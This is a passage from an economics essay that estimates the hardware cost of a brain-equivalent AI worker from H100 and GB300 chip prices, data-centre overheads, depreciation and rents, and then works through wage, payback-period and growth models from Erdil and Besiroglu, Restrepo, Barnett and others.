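Memory limits make sharing even more important. Even the GB300, a newer NVIDIA chip, has only 278 gigabytes of memory. A brain's synapses store 60 terabytes or more. An AI worker that needed a private store that large would occupy at least 216 GB300s, however little arithmetic it did. The usual calculation implicitly assumes that AI workers share one stored copy of the model and each keep only a small amount of separate information.

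Erdil and Besiroglu assume 40% utilisation and call this conservative. It gives the following costs for 10^15 FLOP/s at $30,000 per H100:

| H100 speed used | Peak FLOP/s | Chips per AI worker | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 0.99 × 10^15 | 2.5 | $76,000 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1.98 × 10^15 | 1.26 | $38,000 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3.96 × 10^15 | 0.63 | $19,000 |

At 10% utilisation, every cost in the table would be four times higher. Quoted utilisation rates are worth checking, because data-centre operators also use the word for the share of their power capacity in use, and a chip can draw plenty of power while it waits for data.

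### What the chip price leaves out

A chip needs a server with ordinary processors, memory and storage, plus cables and switches to connect it to other chips. The servers need a building, cooling and a connection to the power grid. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports the broker Bernstein's cost breakdown for the GB200, the predecessor of the GB300. A rack of 72 chips costs about $5.9 million, or $82,000 per chip. Of that total, $3.4 million is for computing hardware and $2.5 million is for physical infrastructure.

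The chip itself accounts for less than half of this. According to Epoch AI's data on chip prices, the GB200 delivers 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 priced at $26,000. Since the GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast, its price must be around $37,000. The full cost is then 2.2 times the price of the chip. At the same ratio, an H100 priced at $30,000 has a full cost of $66,000.

Data centre capacity is usually measured in power, so the cost per gigawatt gives another check on the total. Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs $35 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts it at $38 billion up front plus $0.9 billion a year in operating expenses. NVIDIA has said $50 billion to $60 billion, though Bernstein thought the company was probably assuming later, more expensive chips.

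The operating expenses are small. In Epoch AI's model of a US data centre, electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, cooling and other overheads add 14% to the computers' power use, and the site runs at 71% of its capacity on average. A gigawatt of capacity therefore needs about $590 million of electricity a year. Staff, maintenance, taxes and other costs add about $300 million.

Epoch AI estimates that the rest of the server raises an H100's power draw from 700 watts to 1,270. A megawatt can therefore run about 785 of these chips, and each chip's share of the operating expenses is roughly $1,150 a year, a small deduction from a wage of $50,000 or more. The up-front outlay affects the payback period much more, so leaving out the server and the building causes a bigger error than leaving out the electricity.

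Epoch AI adapted its data-centre model from an earlier one by Amelia Michael, which assumed H100 servers and gave a full yearly cost of $10.8 million per megawatt. That cost includes a return for investors and the up-front spending, spread over the life of the equipment. It comes to $13,800 per chip a year, or $1.57 an hour. In Epoch AI's newer model, which assumes GB200s, the up-front spending is about 4.5 times the yearly cost. If the ratio is similar for the H100, its up-front cost is about $62,000 per chip, close to the $66,000 above.

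This calculation doesn't include the cost of a robot body, so the AI worker can only do jobs that a person could do at a computer. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000, more than all the computing hardware in this calculation.

### Checking the $15,000 worker

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that an AI worker costs $15,000. In a footnote, they assume an H100 that does 4 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, with 40% utilisation, and costs of $30,000 for the chip and $30,000 for energy over three years. They conclude that computing hardware provides about 2 × 10^18 FLOP per year for each dollar spent.

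Their inputs can be multiplied out in three steps:

1. At 40% of 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the chip does 1.6 × 10^15 useful operations a second. A year has 31.6 million seconds, so that makes 5 × 10^22 FLOP a year.
2. Dividing by the $30,000 chip gives 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar. Dividing by $60,000, to include the energy bill, gives 0.8 × 10^18.
3. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s does 3.16 × 10^22 FLOP a year. The cost per AI worker is $19,000 for the chip alone and $38,000 with energy.

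The published $15,000 leaves out the energy bill, even though the footnote lists it. The rest of the gap comes from rounding 1.7 up to 2 and 3.16 down to 3, both of which make the worker cheaper.

Over three years the chip does 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing that by $60,000, which includes energy, gives 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, near 2 × 10^18. At that rate, a brain's yearly computation costs about $12,500. This is the cost of running an AI worker for one year, with the hardware's price spread over its life. Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model requires the outlay for adding one more worker, which is three times as much.

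The $30,000 energy estimate is far too high. An H100 and its share of the server and cooling, running at full power for three years, would use about $3,200 of electricity at Epoch AI's price. But $30,000 is nearly right for the server, network and building, so the $60,000 total is close to the full cost by coincidence.

The more serious problem is the 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, because that is the sparse speed. Correcting each point in turn raises the cost like this:

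| | Cost per AI worker |
|---|---|
| As published | $15,000 |
| Chip only, without the rounding | $19,000 |
| Using the dense speed | $38,000 |
| Adding the server, network and building | $83,000 |

(The dense figure matches the $38,000 that includes energy only because halving the speed has the same effect as doubling the cost.)

In their model, an AI worker that costs $15,000 brings explosive growth if the economy saves at least 20% of its output. At $83,000, the economy would have to save 66%, well above the 40% that they say East Asian countries have reached. They warn that they don't strongly endorse the calculation, and that such growth looks unlikely at current prices if a brain takes 10^16 FLOP/s. But their result is also fragile at 10^15 FLOP/s, where it depends on hardware getting cheaper.

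For a quick estimate, 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar is a better round number than 2 × 10^18. It gives a chip cost of $32,000 per AI worker, which is close to the dense result and easy to remember. The server and building cost extra.

### How long the hardware lasts

Spending $83,000 on equipment is easier to justify if it works for seven years than if it is worthless after three. Spread evenly over the equipment's life, the cost is about $12,000 a year over seven years, or $28,000 a year over three.

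There isn't much evidence on how often chips break. Epoch AI found two useful records and calculated the average time between failures per chip from each. The average was 2.9 years in a cluster of 18,688 older NVIDIA chips that researchers followed for six years. It was about nine years for the 16,384 H100s Meta used to train Llama 3.1, based on 268 chip-related failures reported in 54 days. Operators can fix some failures without replacing the chip, so these figures are lower limits on how long chips last. Epoch AI settled on a lifespan of five years.

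Investors argue more about obsolescence. A chip that still works may lose most of its value when a much better one comes out. According to Epoch AI, A100s and H100s seem to have sold for about half their original price two years after release. In 2025 the short seller Michael Burry accused big technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming that AI chips keep their value for longer than they do. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since described the company's hardware as durable, productive and in high demand among renters, according to a Korean news report (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*).

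The disagreement over how long computing equipment lasts has a large effect on the annual cost. Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data centre costs about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

The rental market in 2026 has supported Huang's position. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), reported that customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier, with some renewals running to 2028. SemiAnalysis earns money from this market, but it checks its figures against actual transactions. However, this evidence comes from a shortage, and old chips could lose value quickly if new ones become plentiful. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that typical advertised rents for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, while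 rents for newer chips rose.

Five years is a reasonable assumption for a chip's useful life, which means replacing a fifth of the chips each year. If AI workers could earn a human wage, the useful life might be longer. An old H100 that still did most of a $50,000 job would be worth its $1,150 of running costs long after better chips appeared, unless the owner needed its power or floor space for the new ones.

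### The sum at late-2026 prices

The H100 went on sale in 2022, and its purchase price has changed little since. Epoch AI uses $30,000 for 2023 and $26,000 for 2025. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found listings of $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026. Spheron rents out chips, so it benefits when buying looks expensive, but its range includes both of Epoch AI's figures, and $30,000 is still a fair figure.

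The GB300 is a good choice for a more recent chip because it accounted for more of the spending in Epoch AI's data than any other chip at the end of 2025. NVIDIA advertises 720 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision for a rack of 72, or 10 × 10^15 per chip. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists the dense speed as 5 × 10^15 per chip, so the doubling for sparsity has to be removed here as well. Epoch AI's data imply a price of about $42,000 per chip. Adding the server, network and building at the same ratio as before brings the total to $92,000.

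| | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per AI worker, at 40% utilisation | 1.26 | 0.5 |
| Cost per AI worker, chips only | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Cost per AI worker, full outlay | $83,000 | $46,000 |
| Rent per chip per hour | $2.74 to $3.53 | $5.00 to $10.85 |
| Rent per AI worker per year | $30,000 to $39,000 | $22,000 to $48,000 |

A buyer in late 2026 would therefore spend around $46,000 on a brain's worth of new hardware, about 50% more than Besiroglu's $30,000. The true figure may be higher. SemiAnalysis reports that a jump in memory chip prices in early 2026 led manufacturers to raise server prices by much more than their own costs rose. At NVIDIA's figure of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, the cost would be $52,000 to $63,000 per AI worker.

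The rents are for every hour of the year. The lower H100 rent, from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), is what customers paid in mid-October. The higher one is the median of 36 advertised rates in the same week. For the GB300, SemiAnalysis gives a retail rent of $5.00 an hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the closely related B300 at $10.85 an hour at the end of November. The size of that gap suggests the two sources cover different kinds of contract. Spheron found H100 rents from $2.20 to $12.29 an hour, depending on the provider.

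Rent is a yearly expense, so it can't replace the purchase cost in the formula. Someone who rents has no hardware to pay off and makes a profit if the AI worker earns more than the rent. The two are easy to confuse because $30,000 happens to be both the price of one bare H100 and a year's rent for an H100-based AI worker.

Owning is much cheaper than renting if a company can get the chips. SemiAnalysis calculates that a large cloud company pays $2.31 an hour for a GB300 it owns, including power and the cost of capital. On that basis, an AI worker costs about $10,000 a year, less than half of what a renter pays even at the $5.00 rate.

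### Cheaper computation and dearer rents

The price of computing has been falling. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that it halves every 2.5 years, which would make computing 16 times cheaper in a decade. Epoch AI's newer data show faster progress, with computing performance per dollar growing by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (plausible range 36% to 66%). At 49%, it doubles every 1.7 years and increases more than fiftyfold in a decade.

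Three years is a short period to extrapolate from, especially because the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300.

Epoch AI's measure also overstates the newest chips' gains for this purpose. It multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, and the GB300 gets its highest score from 4-bit arithmetic. By that measure, the GB300 offers 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. For dense 8-bit arithmetic, it offers only about 1.6 times as much, slightly less than the older GB200. The full 49% trend therefore applies only if the AI worker's software could use numbers with fewer and fewer bits.

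Other costs could fall more slowly. Buildings and power lines don't get 49% better each year, although a chip that does more work per watt needs less of both for the same work. In *GATE*, a growth model that Epoch AI published in 2025, the rate of hardware improvement depends on research spending rather than being fixed, and expanding the stock of chips too quickly raises the cost.

A large part of what buyers pay for chips is profit for the designer. Epoch AI finds that Google's TPU v6e provides almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100 if the TPU's cost includes only what Google pays its manufacturing partners. At the same 40% utilisation, the chips for one AI worker would cost less than $6,000. An outside customer couldn't buy them at that price, but it is a better guide to what society gives up to make the hardware.

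Rents, however, have risen. According to SemiAnalysis, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. That raises the yearly rent for an AI worker on H100s from $19,000 to $26,000 for the same hardware. List prices were still rising in the autumn. IntuitionLabs reports that Amazon's price for H100s that customers reserve and pay for in advance rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October. In Sarı's index, the typical advertised rent for the newest chips more than doubled in two years, from $2.12 to $5.45, partly because the mix of listings changed.

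SemiAnalysis attributes the increase in rents mainly to demand from AI agents and from image and video generation, at a time when factories couldn't supply enough chips and memory. Better AI may push rents up further by making each hour on a chip more valuable.

Whether to use purchase costs or rents depends on the question. A company that wants to hire AI workers this year has to pay the going rent, even if the cost of computation is falling. A forecast of how fast a whole economy could multiply its AI workers should start from what the hardware costs to build, because high rents mostly transfer money from chip users to chip owners, who can spend it on more chips.

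## Deciding what an AI worker would earn

Buying enough new hardware to match a brain's computing power costs about $46,000 at late-2026 prices, and running it adds little. To estimate the payback period, a forecaster also has to decide what the hardware would earn. Besiroglu used $50,000 to $100,000 a year and Shulman's estimate was close to $1 million, though both started from what people earn today.

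### Whose wage to use

Half of US full-time employees earned more than $1,232 a week, or about $64,000 a year, in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). The bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives software developers a median of $135,980 a year, with the top tenth earning more than $214,670.

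Pay is much lower in most of the world. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, puts its members' average wage at $44,439 in 2024, and its figures for other large economies go as low as $2,514, in Indonesia. Besiroglu told the Dwarkesh Podcast that world output is about $10,000 a year per person. The average worker earns roughly the same amount, because a little under half of all people have jobs and workers receive a little over half of output. Rappler, a Philippine news site, reported a higher estimate from the International Labour Organization, $1,480 a month, but that figure is old and leaves out the self-employed and the poorest countries.

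| Basis for the AI worker's earnings | Earnings per year | Payback on $46,000 |
|---|---|---|
| World output per person | $10,000 | 5.2 years |
| Average wage, OECD countries | $44,000 | 13 months |
| Median US full-time earnings | $64,000 | 9 months |
| Average cost of a US full-time employee | $108,000 | 5 months |
| Median US software developer | $136,000 | 4 months |
| Average US employee's hourly cost, around the clock | $473,000 | 5 weeks |

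The hardware is the same in every row, but the payback period varies about fiftyfold. An AI worker earning $10,000 a year would take slightly more than five years to repay the cost of its hardware, which is likely to last only five.

Software can serve customers anywhere with an internet connection, so the first buyers would put their AI workers into well-paid jobs in rich countries. A US wage is therefore reasonable for estimating the first buyers' profits, but it is a poor guide to how fast the world economy could grow, because most of the world's work pays far less.

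AI workers probably wouldn't all earn a software developer's salary, even though copies of a program share the same training and could all do the job if one could. The US has only about 1.7 million software developer jobs. Once AI workers had filled those, any others would have to do other work, probably for less money.

### What the employer pays and what the chip owner gets

A firm choosing between a person and an equally good AI worker would compare the AI's price with the full cost of employing the person, which includes benefits as well as wages. In June 2026, full-time private-sector employees cost $54.00 per hour worked, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). Wages made up $36.97 of this, and paid leave, insurance and other benefits made up the rest. Over 2,000 hours, the full cost is $108,000, of which wages are about $74,000.

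The chip's owner would not receive all of that money. Customers would need to save something to make switching worthwhile, and the software's developer would also want a share. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, described the current split in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He said AI companies pay $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt of computing capacity, while Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt.

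On those numbers, the hardware's owner gets 20% to 30% of the revenue. If an AI worker earned $108,000 and the split stayed the same, the owner would receive $22,000 to $32,000, and the payback period would rise from five months to between 1.5 and 2.2 years. The software company's share isn't lost to the economy as a whole, since the company can spend its profits on more chips. But someone who buys chips to rent them out should leave that share out when calculating the payback period.

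### How many hours it works

A year has 8,760 hours, of which a full-time employee works about 2,000. The average for all US workers was 1,789 hours in 2023, according to FRED's *Average Annual Hours Worked by Persons Engaged for United States*. An AI worker that worked at a human pace without stopping would do 4.4 times as much in a year as a full-time employee.

The AI worker might not have paying work for all that time. A program that writes code can work overnight, but one that phones customers can work only while they are awake. If the AI worker were busy half the time, it would still do 2.2 times as much as a person. This idle time is separate from the 40% utilisation in the hardware cost, which allows for delays while the chip is working. Lowering both the utilisation and the share of time the AI worker is busy to cover the same idle hours would count those hours twice.

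The comparison between pay and rent also depends on whether it is made per hour or per year. Renting the half a GB300 that an AI worker needs costs $2.50 to $5.40 an hour, while an employee costs $54, or 10 to 20 times as much. The gap is much narrower per year, with the employee costing $108,000 and the rent $22,000 to $48,000.

### The value of one more worker

In the standard theory, competition sets wages equal to what one more worker would add to output, given the equipment and number of workers an economy already has. Suppose the first fruit picker in a small orchard brings in $200 a day, the second adds $160, and the third, fourth and fifth add $120, $80 and $40. Together the five bring in $600, an average of $120 each. But the farmer won't pay the fifth picker more than $40, and if all five are equally good, none of the others can demand more either.

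In economists' terms, $120 is the average return and $40 is the marginal return. Today's wages are marginal returns for today's number of workers, so an investor can't infer from them what the hundred-millionth AI worker would earn. A hundred million AI workers would cost $4.6 trillion, roughly four times what Dylan Patel says companies are investing in AI infrastructure this year. Investment could plausibly reach that level in a boom.

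Matthew Barnett, in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, shows the effect with a common formula for output, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

output = A × L^a × K^b

Here L is labour, K is capital, and A is technology. The exponents a and b set how strongly output responds to labour and capital. The wage is the extra output per unit of added labour, or a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Erdil estimates that 1% more labour adds 0.6% to output, so a is 0.6. If capital and technology stay the same, the wage is then proportional to L^(−0.4).

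| Labour supply, compared with today | Output, compared with today | Value of one more worker, as a share of today's wage | Average value of the added workers, as a share of today's wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 76% | 86% |
| 10 times | 4 times | 40% | 55% |
| 100 times | 16 times | 16% | 25% |

An investor deciding whether to buy another chip should look at the value of one more worker. The average value per worker is useful for working out how much all the AI workers together have added to output.

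Running AI workers around the clock makes the wage fall further. The US has 122 million full-time employees. On this formula, adding 100 million AI workers with human hours would lower the wage by 21%. If they worked nonstop, they would supply as much labour as 438 million people, and the wage would fall by 46%. Each AI worker would still earn about 3 times as much as it would with human hours, compared with 4.4 times if the extra hours didn't lower the wage.

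These numbers apply only if equipment and technology stay fixed, which is unrealistic over more than a few years. Barnett points out that AI could also speed up construction and research, and both would raise wages.

### Chip rents could rise

Once the software existed, people would have a strong reason to close a gap of 10 to 20 times between the cost of an employee and the rent on equivalent hardware. Firms would bid up chip rents, and AI workers would compete with people for jobs, which would push pay down.

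Dwarkesh Patel expects rents to do much of the adjusting, at least for a while. His figure of over $250,000 a year for an H100 that could do a software engineer's job, from his July 2026 post for Dwarkesh Podcast, assumes that engineers' pay holds up and that chip makers can't quickly meet the extra demand. (It was 15 times the spot price in July, but only about ten times what customers were paying in mid-October.)

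The $250,000 figure is high for one engineer's work, since the median developer costs about $199,000 with benefits added at the average rate. But Patel counts only one salary for the chip. If it worked all 8,760 hours of the year, its work would be worth nearly $600,000 at the median developer's hourly pay. So $250,000 is a fairly cautious estimate of what the chip would produce, provided developers' pay doesn't fall.

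Patel defends that condition by comparing AI workers to immigrants. Economists generally believe that high-skilled immigration doesn't reduce wages in the long run, because a larger skilled workforce can specialise and invent more. The belief that newcomers must take work from others is called the lump of labour fallacy, because it assumes that an economy has a fixed amount of work. Patel applies the same reasoning to 10 million extra software engineers, though he concedes that the shock might be too large and fast for it to hold.

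Ten million engineers would be almost six times the number of software developer jobs in the US. If customers spent the same total on developers as they do now, pay would fall by 85%, to about $20,000. For pay to stay the same, customers would have to spend nearly seven times as much.

In his interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel guessed that a gigawatt of computing could support about a million white-collar workers. Dylan Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts this year, enough for 30 million workers at that ratio. At $250,000 each, they would cost $7.5 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of US output. Customers wouldn't pay that much for software engineering, so most of the chips would have to do other jobs. The rent on a chip would then depend on the least valuable job that still used one, which is probably closer to ordinary office work. Dylan Patel similarly said that the cost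 of a software engineer would fall if there were a million new ones.

Immigration is also an imperfect comparison because the number of skilled people who can move to a country is limited, whereas investors can keep adding AI workers for as long as it is profitable. The evidence on immigration may be a good reason to think pay would stay high after the first few million AI workers were added, but it is weak evidence that pay could stay at 10 or 20 times the cost of the hardware while investors kept building more.

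One reader of Dwarkesh Podcast objected that the post "conflates value with price". An engineer's output may be worth $250,000, but the chip rents for that much only if users have to outbid each other for it. Another suggested that $250,000 might be right for the first jobs AI takes over, with the rent falling to $50,000 later.

Recent deals offer some support for both Patel and his critics. He reports that Google is paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GB200s and GB300s, or $11.20 an hour per chip. That is about twice the spot price at the time, so rents rise when AI becomes more useful. But half a chip at that rate still costs $5.60 an hour, about a tenth of the cost of an employee.

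Dylan Patel explained that rents might lag behind because most builders agree on a price before they build. They need a customer's commitment to borrow the money. SpaceX could charge so much because its data centres were already running. Patel expects most computing to sell for less than $20 million a year per megawatt at the end of 2027, even though the leading AI companies' revenue could reach $70 million or $80 million per megawatt.

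Patel also admits that forecasts of scarcity have a poor record. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a basket of metals would become more expensive over ten years, and lost. Patel thinks chips are different because manufacturers can't expand production as easily as miners can. But he expects computing to become cheap again once robots can make computers out of sand and copper, so his forecast of high rents applies only to the years before that.

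### Wages could fall to the cost of computation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out where wages would eventually settle. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI will be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computation, and that the supply of computation will grow without limit. In his model, labour and computation are the only scarce inputs, doubling both doubles output, and under competition each earns the value of what it adds.

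Suppose an AI needs 10^15 FLOP/s to do a job. If a person does the job, that computing is free to do something else, and the person's contribution is whatever the computing then produces. An employer won't pay more than that, because it could rent the computing instead, and it can't pay much less, because another employer would offer more. So the wage ends up equal to the rent on 10^15 FLOP/s for the hours the person works.

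Some jobs might still be done only by people. Restrepo calls work "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and suggests hospitality and crafts as possible examples. This work would pay less than the rent on the computing needed to automate it, because if it paid more, someone would automate it.

At current rental prices, 2,000 hours of a brain's worth of computing costs $5,000 to $11,000. A large cloud company that owns its chips pays about $2,300 for the same computing. A US employee whose pay fell to those levels would lose most of their income.

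But Restrepo's result doesn't imply that this will happen. It makes wages and rents equal, which they would also be if rents rose to $54 an hour, so his argument is compatible with Patel's. The level at which they become equal depends on how quickly and cheaply companies can make more chips. Restrepo's model leaves this out, since it treats the growth of computing as given and includes no cost of building a chip. In *Discussion*, a response to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) urge economists to add chip production to models like this.

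Restrepo also looks at how wages would adjust. If computing is scarce when AI learns to do a job, wages adjust gradually. If computing is plentiful and only the software was missing, workers earn a premium for their scarce skill until AI takes over the last part of the job that only people could do, and then their pay drops suddenly. In the simple chip calculation, the software arrives for chips that are already on sale, which is closer to the sudden case. Today's wage is then a particularly bad guide to what an AI worker would earn, because it includes a premium that the software would remove.

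Workers' share of output shrinks in either case. If computers did ten times as much useful computation as all workers combined, labour would receive at most one eleventh of output. No one's pay would have to fall, because output would be much larger.

Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If people earned less than that in the AI economy, moving some of them into the zone would increase total output. That can't happen if competition has already put everyone to their best use.

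Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources. The people in the zone would then have to compete with AI companies for land and energy. Thompson and colleagues raise the same problem with rare earth minerals and consider the benefits to workers "much less assured". They add that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. In the past, wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

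They also question whether computing will become cheap enough. Many tasks cost far more to do with AI than with people, and progress in chips has slowed. They cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision can already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automating halved every year. High costs would protect wages but also delay the investor's profits, since an AI worker that costs more than a person can't pay for itself at a person's wage.

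### Wages below subsistence

Barnett takes the argument furthest, putting the probability that human wages fall below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

He argues that, in the short run, AI workers could multiply much faster than the equipment they work with. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would be a huge undertaking. If there were too many workers for the available equipment, one more would add very little to output.

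With an exponent of 0.6 and no new equipment or technology, the formula implies that pay would fall 30-fold, from $64,000 to about $2,100, only if there were about 5,000 times as much labour as today. Pay would fall faster if workers and equipment were harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes. But the amount of equipment is unlikely to stay fixed while the workforce grows that much, and Barnett himself thinks new technology could keep wages up for many years.

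In the long run, he expects land and energy to be the limit. If labour and capital could grow together without running short of anything, wages would stay the same. But if output also depends on a fixed amount of land, doubling labour and capital less than doubles output, so wages fall. For example, if land had an exponent of 0.1, doubling everything else would lower wages by 7%, and a thousandfold increase would halve them.

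Better technology could easily make up for losses that gradual, so Barnett's conclusion depends on progress slowing down. He argues that it eventually must. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument that progress can't continue forever, but it is weak evidence about the next 20 years.

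In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence because workers would starve and the labour supply would shrink. AI removes this floor, since an AI worker needs only enough income to cover its energy and hardware.

People who disagree with Barnett often appeal to comparative advantage. Even if AI were better at everything, both sides would gain if people specialised in the work where their disadvantage was smallest. Barnett accepts this but replies that it guarantees only some benefit from trade, so people could all have jobs and still earn too little to buy food.

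He lists several things that could keep wages up, including laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer dealing with people, and distrust of AI in management and government. Besiroglu was more optimistic about the near term, telling Patel that wages "could still be very high for a while at least". Low wages wouldn't necessarily make people poor. Barnett expects that many could live comfortably on investments, government support or charity.

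### What the payback period measures

The payback period at today's wage measures how quickly an early buyer could recover the cost of the hardware, before rents, wages and chip prices adjust. Later buyers would take longer to recover it.

Suppose an AI worker costs $46,000 and earns $108,000 a year at first, but competition halves the earnings of every AI worker each year. Ignoring running costs, the first buyer would recover the cost in 6 months, compared with 5 if earnings stayed constant. Someone who bought the same hardware a year later would need 15 months. Someone who waited two years would never recover the cost, because the worker would earn only $39,000 in total from then on.

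Investors who expected this would stop buying hardware before earnings fell that far, so earnings would level off. At today's hardware costs, earnings couldn't stay below about $10,000 a year for long, because new AI workers would no longer be worth building. At $10,000 a year, the payback period would be about five years, which is how long the hardware lasts.

Earnings could also settle much higher. If investors built offices, factories and machines along with the AI workers, each worker would have more to work with and wages would fall less. Investors would keep buying chips only until the returns were no better than on other investments, and those returns could be high in a fast-growing economy. A forecaster who applies the five-month figure to several years of growth assumes that every later buyer will recover their costs as quickly as the first.

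## Turning a payback period into a growth rate

If an asset repays its cost in T years and its owner spends all the earnings on more of the same asset, the stock doubles in 0.693T years. An AI worker that costs $46,000 and earns $108,000 a year pays for itself in about 5 months, so the owner's stock would double in about 3.5 months. One company could grow that fast as long as its purchases were too small to affect wages or chip prices.

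A national economy would grow more slowly because people consume most of what it produces, hardware wears out, and extra workers need buildings and machines before they can produce much.

### From one owner to an economy

Suppose owners reinvest only 20% of what their AI workers earn. The growth rate is then 0.2 divided by the payback period in years, or 47% at the figures above, and the doubling time rises from 3.5 months to 18. If a fifth of the hardware also stops working each year, growth falls by another 20 percentage points, to 27%, and the doubling time reaches 2.6 years. The rule is:

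growth rate = (saving rate ÷ payback period) − depreciation

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of economists' models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) use the same rule for an economy in which machines can do all the work. They multiply by the number of machines one machine can build in a year instead of dividing by the payback period.

Hardware wear lengthens the doubling time most when growth is already slow. Losing a fifth of the hardware each year would add only about ten days if everything were reinvested, but more than a year if 20% were.

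Besiroglu's estimate of a one-year doubling time, given on the Dwarkesh Podcast, would require owners to reinvest 21% to 42% of what their chips earn, if nothing wears out. Those are realistic saving rates for an economy, so his estimate was less arbitrary than it sounded. But it still uses today's wage and leaves out everything an AI worker needs apart from its own hardware.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, ran into a similar problem with robots. They imagine a $100,000 humanoid robot that works day and night and does six times as much as a labourer paid $40,000. It would earn $240,000 a year and repay its price in 5 months, which they first treat as the doubling time. With full reinvestment, the doubling time would be 3.5 months. They then lengthen it to between one and two years, mostly because the robot's price includes only a small charge for the factory that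 made it. If a factory's cost is normally spread over ten years, an industry doubling in one year must pay for a second factory ten times as fast. Removing the cost of human office work from the robot's price brings their estimate back to about a year or less. They describe the note as rough, but the point about factories also applies to chips.

### The 2023 model in steps

Erdil and Besiroglu's paper has a model that pays for the equipment as well as the workers. Erdil and Besiroglu start from the same kind of formula that Barnett used for wages:

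Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Y is yearly output, L is the number of workers, human or AI, and K is the dollar value of all other capital. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both workers and capital doubles output. (The 0.7 is a little higher than the 0.6 that Erdil gave Patel.) The model holds A, the level of technology, constant.

Each year the economy invests a share s of its output. Part of this buys AI workers at c dollars each, and the rest buys other capital. In the long run, growth is fastest when the split matches the exponents, with 70% of investment going to AI workers and 30% to other capital. The economy then has $3 of other capital for every $7 of AI workers.

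The growth rate comes from comparing what an equipped worker costs with what it produces. At c = $15,000:

1. The AI worker needs 3/7 of $15,000, or $6,400, in other capital. The package costs $21,400.
2. According to the output formula, the package produces A × 6,400^0.3 a year, which is about $32,400.
3. Each dollar invested therefore yields $1.51 of output a year, and the package repays its cost in 8 months.
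4. The economy invests 20% of that output, so it grows at 0.2 × 1.51, or 30% a year.

The same steps with symbols in place of numbers give a growth rate of 0.54 × A × s × c^(−0.7).

The remaining unknown is A, which Erdil and Besiroglu fit to the US economy of 2019. It produced about $20 trillion with 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital, so the equation to solve is:

20 trillion = A × (180 million)^0.7 × (70 trillion)^0.3

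The answer is A ≈ 2,337, which makes the growth rate:

g ≈ 1262 × s × c^(−0.7)

Elsewhere the paper lists 165 million US workers instead of 180 million. Using the lower number would raise A and the growth rate by 6%, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in c. Fitting A to US data matters more, because it assumes that an AI worker would produce as much as the average American with the same equipment.

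### What the formula gives

The table ignores wear. Its growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 30% means that output rises 35% over a year. The two higher costs are the full outlays for GB300 and H100 hardware from the earlier calculation.

| Cost per AI worker | Growth, saving 20% | Doubling time | Growth, saving 40% | Doubling time | Saving rate needed to double in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
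| $15,000 | 30% | 2.3 years | 60% | 1.2 years | 46% |
| $30,000 | 19% | 3.7 years | 37% | 1.9 years | 75% |
| $46,000 | 14% | 5.0 years | 27% | 2.5 years | 101% |
| $83,000 | 9% | 7.6 years | 18% | 3.8 years | 152% |

A lasting one-year doubling time is hard to reach. Even at $15,000, the economy would have to save 46% of its output, more than double the 20% in the paper's main example. At $46,000, even saving all output would fall slightly short.

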